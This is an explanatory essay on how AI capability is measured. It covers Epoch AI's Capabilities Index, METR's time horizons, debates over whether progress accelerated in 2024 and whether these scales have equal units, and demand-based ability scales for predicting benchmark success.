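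The scores also don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so researchers have to choose them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense in reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

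The index now uses a Bayesian fit, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of one best value. A model's ECI is the mean of its plausible values, and the published 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The amount of noise in the fit varies by benchmark and is greatest at an expected score of 50%, shrinking towards 0 and 100%. A model now qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90%, because scores outside that band give little information about its place on the scale. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't assume that newer models are more capable.

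In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *Overview* gave the number of benchmarks as 41. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reported that seven newly tracked benchmarks also feed into the index.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 edition of the index. It lists some of the models that ranked first when they were released, either overall or among models without long reasoning.

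| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | set by convention |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | set by convention |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

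Later that month, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167, about 41 points above GPT-4.

All these values are provisional. Epoch AI warns that a model's ECI can change even if nobody retests it, because every new result changes the joint fit. GPT-4's score has barely changed between editions (125.7, 125.8 and 126.2), but the score of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rose from 134.9 in an earlier edition to 140.6 in the September one. That 5.7-point rise is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months later. The change of fitting method may explain part of the rise. A chart that mixes values from different editions could show progress that never happened.

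The intervals also make close rankings doubtful. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first among 198 models, scoring 161 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. By September the gap was 0.8 points, while each model's interval was about 6 points wide. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the chance that Fable 5 is more capable is only about 60%. Shared errors, such as those from misjudging the difficulty of a benchmark both models took, would partly cancel, making the order somewhat more certain.

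Uncertainty is smallest for models that score close to GPT-5 and grows with distance from it. GPT-5.1 has an ECI of 149.6 and an interval 2.3 points wide. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha 7B, a weak model from 2023, has an ECI of 54 and an interval that runs from 33 to 72. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the intervals measure only the uncertainty in each model's position relative to those two. The strongest models' positions depend most on new, hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, because most models still score close to zero on them.

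### What ten points predict

Epoch AI says that an ECI of 150 means nothing in isolation, but the equation can convert a gap between two models into test scores. A gap of ten points multiplies the odds of success by e^(10α), where α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

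| Expected score | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| At ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| At ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| At ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |

Ten points therefore multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI should be the harder benchmark for the weaker model and the easier one for the stronger model, which could not happen in the Rasch model. Further up the scale, ten points make little difference to the ARC-AGI score, which should be 96% for a model at 160 and 99% for a model at 170.

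These are expected scores, and individual models' scores can be far from them. In the earlier edition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 nano, at particular reasoning-effort settings, both had an ECI of 139.2 but scored 58% and 74% on the mathematics competition. On FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark, GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 142, scored 19%, while a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a higher ECI of 146 scored 10%. Ho and colleagues report that on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions account for 71% of the variance on average. That is a good result for a single number per model, though the predicted scores were also used in the fit.

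A better check is to compare the index with a measure that was not used to fit it. Ho and colleagues used the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long skilled humans take. They fitted a linear relationship between the index and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, and kept the rest for validation. The index accounted for 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

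The 85% result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because newer models have higher values on both measures. That alone is enough to produce a strong correlation, as with the invented poetry and chess scores. A stricter check would compare models released in the same few months to see whether those with a higher ECI also have longer time horizons.

### The mix of benchmarks

The general factor makes a single number a fair summary of most models, but the exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They also cite Greg Burnham, who found a second component in nearly the same data. This component,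 which he called "Claudiness", distinguishes models that are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

The ECI of a specialised model therefore depends on which benchmarks are in the pool. For example, a hypothetical model that performs like a 160 on coding and a 150 on everything else would have an ECI of about 152 if two of ten equally informative benchmarks tested coding. If Epoch AI then added five more coding benchmarks, its ECI would rise to about 154.7, although the model had not changed. Real benchmarks are not equally informative, and a steep benchmark close to a model's level has the most influence, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

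Adding tests can also stretch the whole scale. Suppose the new coding benchmarks reduce Claude 3.5 Sonnet's distance from GPT-5 by 10% before rescaling. Epoch AI fixes that distance at 20 points, so rescaling would increase every other distance by 11%. A model at 160 would move to 161.1, even though its lead over GPT-5 before rescaling had not changed.

The fit also depends on how a benchmark's makers report its scores. If they split the benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and published a score for each, the fit would count it twice. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and would prefer to use results on individual questions, where the split would make no difference, but too few benchmarks release that data.

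Epoch AI publishes separate mathematics and software versions of the index, which show how much the mix of benchmarks matters for each model. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these versions keep the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimate each model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model at 160, and less well elsewhere. The scores are rescaled so that every field rises at the same overall pace, so they can show which models are unusually good at mathematics but not whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

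Despite its name, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI made a cyber version by adding 34 benchmarks and refitting the whole collection. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a cyber ECI score but no general one.

Anthropic has built its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, a third party's summary page. Its scores aren't comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public data. Putting two sets of models on the same scale requires tests in common as well as the same equation.

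### Selective and inflated scores

Some of the scores in the index come from the companies that made the models, and Epoch AI accepts that these may be cherry-picked. To offset this, it also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish results however well or badly a model does. This should reduce the bias but not remove it, particularly for older models, because many of their scores come from developers' reports. Ho and colleagues add that outside sources often use different harnesses for different models, which also affects the scores.

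Epoch AI also concedes that developers can train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate those models' capability. If every developer raised its models' log-odds on a benchmark by the same amount, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall and no model's ECI would change, but if only some developers did so, their models would rise relative to the others. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. The real gap between open and proprietary models could therefore be wider than the index shows.

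## Whether these scales can show growth speeding up

Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index, the ECI, grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. But if a point near 145 represents less progress than a point near 120, the score can rise faster even while AI improves at a steady pace.

### A break in April 2024

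Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record when they came out. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint. The date with the smallest squared errors was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, 1.85 times as steep.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also used two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The first favours two lines over one by about 13 to 1, and the second, which is stricter, by about 6 to 1. In 2,000 random resamplings of the data, two lines scored better than one 90% of the time on the first criterion and about 80% on the second. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date is March 2023 to August 2024.

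The early slope averages over an uneven period. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose from 109 in December 2021 to 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. Over the next 13 months it rose by only 1.5 points. Growth could therefore have been fast, then slow, then fast again, rather than slow and then fast. The early scores are too uncertain to show which pattern is right, since the interval for GPT-4's score in that edition is 18 points wide. The later pace seems to have lasted, since GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5 had scored 13 months earlier.

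Epoch AI links the break to reasoning models, but OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of these in the table, in September 2024, five months after the best-fitting date. The growth of METR's time horizon fits that explanation better. It also sped up, by 40%, and Epoch AI dates that break to October 2024.

Epoch AI's later report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best on three measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to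 three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the data don't determine a precise rate.

On the fourth measure, from WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives models five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. Other abilities may not have sped up.

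In November 2026, METR reported a second break, this time at Anthropic. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The test scores, which Globaia says are on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, began rising faster around October 2025. The result also depends on models the public hasn't seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying pace. Anthropic redacted much of METR's reasoning from the published report, so outsiders can't check how much of the break would remain with different benchmarks.

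### The time horizon

The time horizon avoids some of the index's difficulties by taking its unit from human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with three sets of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person seconds. According to Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*, one of the longest is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without duplicating any, which took experts 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

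METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(a(log h − log t))

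Here t is the human time for the task, a is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI. At t = h the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Suppose h is two hours and a is 0.6 for each doubling of task length. The model should then succeed on 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It should succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 24 minutes. If every model had the same a, the two horizons would differ by a constant factor and double at the same rate.

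The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can run. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance on each two-hour task. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the doubling times:

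| Models released from | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. The rows overlap, so the difference between the 2019 and 2024 figures is a sign of acceleration. But changing the tasks also steepened the trend since 2023, because it raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had retested only 14 of its 33 models, and for the trend since 2019 it reused the old estimates for models from before 2023. In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in the fitting that had affected its measurements.

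The horizon becomes less certain as models approach the longest tasks, because a model must fail some tasks for the curve to have a clear upper end. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and was using estimates for the others.

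On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgment. METR's staff asked the models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful. A growth rate from tasks with checkable answers may therefore be a poor guide to progress on work that requires judgment.

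### Why one chart is straight and the other exponential

On an ordinary chart, the ECI has risen in roughly straight lines while the time horizon has curved steeply upwards, because the two organisations plot different quantities. METR's equation has the same form as the ECI's, with log h in place of the capability C and log t in place of the difficulty D. Epoch AI publishes C, but METR publishes the time horizon h instead of its ability parameter, log h. If ability rises by the same amount each year, C follows a straight line and h multiplies by the same factor each year.

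Five points on the ECI correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon. The index's early pace of 8.3 points a year therefore implies a doubling about every seven months, and its later pace of 15.5 points a year implies a doubling about every four months. Epoch AI could also convert the ECI to an exponential scale. If it set GPT-4 at 1 and doubled the value for every five-point gain on the ECI, GPT-5 would score 27 and GPT-6 Astra nearly 290.

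The percentage of tasks completed changes much less sharply than the horizon. In METR's older data, GPT-5 had an average score of 70% and a horizon of 137 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 75% and 289 minutes. The same results can be reported as a gain of five percentage points or as a doubling of the horizon, but neither establishes that Opus 4.5 was twice as capable.

### Units that come from the assumed curve

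In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that none of these measures has equal units of capability. The ECI's units come from the logistic function, which Epoch AI assumed. Epoch AI could have used other S-shaped curves, such as the probit curve, which treats a score as an area under the bell curve, or the complementary log-log curve, P = 1 − exp(−eˣ), which rises slowly from 0% and approaches 100% quickly.

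Suppose that three models, released a year apart, score 27%, 50% and 88% on one benchmark. Each curve converts the scores into positions on its own ability scale, and the distances between the positions are the yearly gains:

| Assumed curve | Gain from 27% to 50% | Gain from 50% to 88% | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Probit | 0.61 | 1.17 | 1.9 |
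| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |

The speed of progress doubles on the logistic scale but rises by only 40% on the complementary log-log scale. With slightly different scores, progress could even speed up on one scale and slow down on the other. If the third model had scored 75%, its gain would have been 10% larger than the previous one on the logistic scale but 12% smaller on the complementary log-log scale.

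Data can sometimes show which curve is right. Chess organisations replaced the bell curve with the logistic because weaker players won more often than the bell curve predicted. AI benchmark data are less useful for this because the curves differ most near 0 and 100%, where scores are noisiest. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, the line explained 86.8% of the variance, compared with 86.4% for the logistic.

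He considers this a fairly minor problem overall. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so a chart of ranks looks much the same. That is reassuring about the general rise, but even with a correlation of 0.97, one curve could have a modest bend that the other lacks, and the claim of acceleration is about such a bend. Ranks also depend on how often companies release models. If a company divided one large advance into 100 small releases, the top rank would rise by 100 instead of one.

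### Benchmarks that change along with the models

Lewis's more serious objection is that people design benchmarks to cover the range where current and upcoming models differ. The index can distinguish better models from changed tests only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, with its own difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the scores can rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

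Newer tests could make growth appear to speed up when it hasn't if they measure a different mix of abilities from older tests. Suppose models steadily gain one unit a year in knowledge and two in reasoning. Tests divided equally between the two would show growth of 1.5 units a year. If designers then switched entirely to reasoning tests, growth would appear to rise by a third, to 2 units a year.

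Many of the benchmarks introduced in 2024 and later concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that their slopes on the ECI average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks, so they separate models more sharply. Without the penalty that Epoch AI uses to limit extreme values, the ratio is about 2. He thinks the same artefact could explain the results on Epoch AI's other measures. The mathematics index accelerated, and all but one of its benchmarks date from 2024 or later. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a low slope, showed no break.

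Lewis finds a similar join between two kinds of task in METR's set. The shortest quarter are single steps of software work, while most of the others require many steps. Small improvements in each step compound over a long task. If a model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from 36% to 67%. Longer tasks should therefore separate models more sharply, and a steady improvement would look faster once models had mastered the short ones. Lewis reports that overall scores on METR's tasks begin to rise faster at about 25%, where the short tasks run out.

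The join also has the odd effect that changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its time horizon by about 25%. The extra passes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

If both series have the same flaw, their agreement on a speed-up in 2024 is much weaker evidence than it seems. But Lewis accepts that his case is far from conclusive. New benchmarks may in fact be sharper, and the index may be right to allow for this. Old benchmarks may also have low slopes because most of the models tested on them were already near the maximum score.

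The dates also weaken his account of the time horizon, though they don't rule it out. In the older METR data that Epoch AI used, GPT-4 already averaged 36% in March 2023, so the best models had passed 25% more than a year and a half before the break in October 2024. GPT-4 does worse in METR's newer data, so the best models may have passed 25% later than the older data suggest.

### Reading the horizon as an amount of capability

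Even with perfect measurements, the time horizon would not show how much more capable one model is than another. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. If each minute represented the same amount of capability, this 426-minute increase would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

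On a logarithmic scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, compared with about six from GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes to Opus 4.5. That is a large but believable advance. The measurement is also doubtful, since the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, hardly longer than the estimate for Opus 4.5. Even with better data, a large jump on a linear scale would not show that the doublings are coming faster, because any quantity that doubles repeatedly gains more in its latest doubling than in all its earlier growth.

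Lewis suspects that the horizon grows exponentially because the time people need multiplies as tasks get harder for them. A doctoral student in mathematics might solve in an hour a problem that would take an amateur weeks, but few would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. Psychologists who time people on tests find a similar pattern, in which differences in ability multiply or divide the time required. If difficulty grows with the logarithm of human time, exponential growth in the horizon means steady growth in ability.

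Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

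If ability grew steadily, this finding implies that the best models' horizons should have risen unusually fast between early 2023 and late 2024, when those models moved through most of the easy stretch, and more slowly afterwards. METR's data show the opposite. Fithian's correction would therefore make the acceleration at the 2024 break larger, whereas the artefact Lewis proposes would make it smaller.

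### Replies and other units

One commenter on Lewis's post says that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with him. Another argues that temperature scales also involve a choice, since the step from 10 to 100 kelvins could count as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000, which would be more useful for some purposes. This commenter would choose the outcome that matters, such as whether a model can help someone make a virus, and look for measurements that predict it. This is sensible advice for specific risks, but it doesn't provide a rate of growth for capability as a whole.

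Epoch AI's checks answer some of the objections. To prevent frequent releases from looking like faster progress, it repeated the analysis with daily values interpolated between record-setting models, and the main conclusions held. It also tested its curves on results it had not used to fit them. These checks make it less likely that the break is due to chance or release dates. But they can't detect a scale that stretches at a certain level, because both the fit and the test would use the stretched scores.

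Measuring tasks in human time offers more protection against that problem. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that human time lets METR put three very different sets of tasks on one scale. Because a task's length depends on how long people take, a new model doesn't change its place on the scale, whereas a new model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty on the ECI. METR also defends its choice of an exponential trend by pointing out that, for models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That is a good reason to describe the horizon's growth as exponential, but it doesn't show that capability grew exponentially.

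The unit still depends on whose completion times are used. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the sample of testers as very small and biased. Lewis reports that METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. If METR used its engineers' times throughout and they were always ten times as fast, a two-hour horizon would become 12 minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change if the engineers' advantage were greater on long tasks than on short ones.

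Money is another unit, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because people already know why they matter. METR has tried one called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI system and human workers achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, assuming $150 an hour. The six AI models tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

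A dollar is the same unit at both ends of that scale, but wages and computing prices change from year to year. Results from one task also can't give a general rate of growth. Revenue covers more of the economy, but it depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product. One commenter notes that Anthropic's revenue, extrapolated, would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years, so evidently a trend can be unsafe to extend even when its units are sound.

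Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The two results can both be correct, because real tasks are messier than METR's, but METR's doubling time can't be used as the growth rate of useful work in general.

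### Findings that hold on any scale

Models keep the same ranking on any scale that preserves their order. The broad rise since 2023 is equally well established, because better models have kept appearing and the differences over several years are much larger than the errors. But whether that rise was linear or exponential depends on the scale.

A smooth change of units can easily turn gradual acceleration into steady growth, but it can't create or remove a sudden change of pace. Suppose that scores rise by 8 points a year up to some date and by 15 afterwards. At the break, both slopes apply to the same level of the scale, so smoothly stretching the scale multiplies them by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. Epoch AI's data don't show whether the change in 2024 was sudden, because there are only 17 data points and the interval for the date of the change is 17 months wide. Epoch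 AI also notes that real accelerations may be more continuous than a method with a single breakpoint assumes.

A sharp break could still come from how the scale was put together, for example where new benchmarks were added, so breaks on a fixed set of tasks are more convincing. Lewis finds that even the raw success rate on METR's tasks began to rise faster around 2024, which a new benchmark can't explain. But the tasks may be unevenly spaced in difficulty, which could also produce a break.

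Comparing groups of models that reach the same level at different times could help to separate the explanations. If the scale has a join at a certain level, each group should appear to speed up when it reaches that level, whereas if AI progress itself sped up in 2024, groups at different levels should speed up together. Closed and open-weight models are the obvious groups to compare, but the gap between them is too short. In Epoch AI's table, the best closed models passed 127 points in April 2024 and the best open ones in July.

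## Describing tasks by the abilities they demand

Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models that take it, so each new result can change every score on its index. An alternative is to judge difficulty from the task itself. If a question requires university chemistry and a little arithmetic, those demands are the same whichever models attempt it. A model's ability is then the level of demand it can handle.

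*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of scales built on this principle. Hernández-Orallo and Kyllonen are among its co-authors. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* about a year later.

### Eighteen scales and their levels

The scales developed from an earlier list of 14 abilities. Hernández-Orallo explains that he and a colleague made the list by merging others from human psychology, animal research and AI. They kept two abilities separate if some natural or artificial system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. This partly answers his own objection to human taxonomies, which may treat two abilities as one because they occur together in people.

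Zhou and colleagues dropped abilities that text can't test, such as hearing, and split some of the others. This gave 11 scales for abilities such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, modelling other minds and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five more scales cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday facts. The last two cover things that make a task harder without requiring any particular ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in books or online, so this scale helps to allow for contamination. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, much like task length in METR's work. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

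Each scale has a rubric, a written guide that describes levels 0 to 5+ and gives three example tasks for each. For the knowledge scales, the levels roughly follow stages of education:

| Level | Stage of education | People who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary school | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | Middle school | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | High school | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | Undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5+ | Graduate | 1 in 10,000 or fewer |

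Zhou and colleagues extended the right-hand column to all the scales as a rule of thumb, so that level 3 in reasoning would be comparable with level 3 in chemistry. Formally, a task's level is the lowest number *l* for which at least 95% of random samples of 10ˡ people would contain someone who gets it right. (The preprint says the highest such number, but it must mean the lowest, because a larger sample is always more likely to contain a right answer.) At level 3, between about 0.3% and 3% of people would succeed. The researchers used this rule to guide how they wrote the rubrics, and did not set the levels by testing thousands of people on each question.

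### Rating the questions

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o read each question with each rubric, reasoned step by step and chose a level, which produced 289,944 ratings.

Five of the study's authors then rated 900 of the questions, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed any ratings that differed by two levels or more and settled smaller differences by majority vote. The measure of agreement, r_WG, compares the variance among ratings with the variance expected if raters chose levels at random. It is 1 for perfect agreement, and 0.7 usually counts as good. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the human raters before discussion, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the final human ratings.

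On a six-level scale, 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.9 levels between two ratings. That sounds small, but each level is a tenfold change in how many people could do the task. The index can also be high when ratings cluster. If the human ratings were spread evenly over levels 2, 3 and 4, a program that always answered 3 would get 0.89. The sample included at least three questions from every level, which makes this less of a worry. (The preprint's main text calls GPT-4o's figures rank correlations, which would be better evidence that it orders questions as people do, but its table gives them as r_WG.)

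### From ratings to an ability level

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues take the questions at each level of that scale and leave out any rated higher on another scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, 3,785 questions qualified and the ability was 4.3. The model answered 62% of these questions correctly. Repeating each of the 699 level-5 questions 500 times would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

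By the rule of thumb, about one person in 2,000 could answer a question at level 4.3. This doesn't mean Llama is better at natural science than 1,999 people in 2,000, because most people who can answer a hard question about enzymes can't answer one about comets, and Llama is tested on both.

### One question worked through

A rater might put the question "How many grams of table salt are in half a litre of a 0.2-molar solution?" (about 5.8) at level 1 for verbal comprehension, level 2 for quantitative reasoning and level 3 for natural science. The natural science rating is higher because the question requires high-school chemistry. Suppose two models attempt it, a small one with strong reasoning and a large one with more knowledge.

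In the supplement to the Nature paper, Zhou and colleagues give a simple formula for such predictions. The chance of coping with each demand is σ(a − d), where a is the model's ability, d is the demand and σ is the logistic function. The formula then averages the chances, for example with a geometric mean. Leaving out its term for guessing, the results are:

| Scale | Demand | Small model's ability | Chance | Large model's ability | Chance |
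|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 1 | 4 | 95% | 4 | 95% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 5 | 95% | 3 | 73% |
| Natural science | 3 | 2 | 27% | 4.3 | 79% |
| Geometric mean | | | 62% | | 82% |

The small model's weakness in chemistry helps explain the prediction. But 62% is too high, because anyone who doesn't know what "molar" means will probably fail, however good their arithmetic. If the question requires all three abilities, and success on each is independent of the others, we should multiply the chances instead, which gives 24% for the small model and 55% for the large one.

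The preprint's illustration has the same problem. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues predict failure because the second ability is two levels short, but the geometric mean gives the model a 52% chance of success. For their main results, they instead train a separate predictor for each model, which can use that model's past answers to learn how the demands combine.

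### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

The ratings also show what a benchmark requires before any model takes it. Zhou and colleagues use them to look for two faults. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its questions cover too few levels of the ability it is meant to measure, and it lacks specificity if they also make substantial demands on other abilities.

The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to test logical reasoning, but it makes considerable demands on almost every scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The reasoning part of LiveBench has a similar problem. This mixing of abilities could help explain why Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same label agreed no better than benchmarks with different labels. TimeQA, TempReason and TimeDial are meant to test reasoning about time, but their questions cover only a narrow range of difficulty.

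Most of the questions are at level 0 for modelling other minds and for spatial reasoning, so a model could improve greatly at either with little effect on its average score.

### Predicting success on new questions

The main predictor is a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It uses the 19 numbers for a question to estimate the chance that a particular model will answer it correctly. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a random forest that uses word embeddings (numbers that represent the words in a question) and with a small Llama model they fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

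They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does using the model's average score, because that is the same for every question. The table gives averages over the 15 models tested, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
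|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The fine-tuned Llama predicts success just as well on familiar tasks, but the ratings predict it better on unfamiliar ones, where predictions are most useful. The probabilities based on the ratings are also more accurate. On benchmarks left out of training, they differ from the actual success rates by 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

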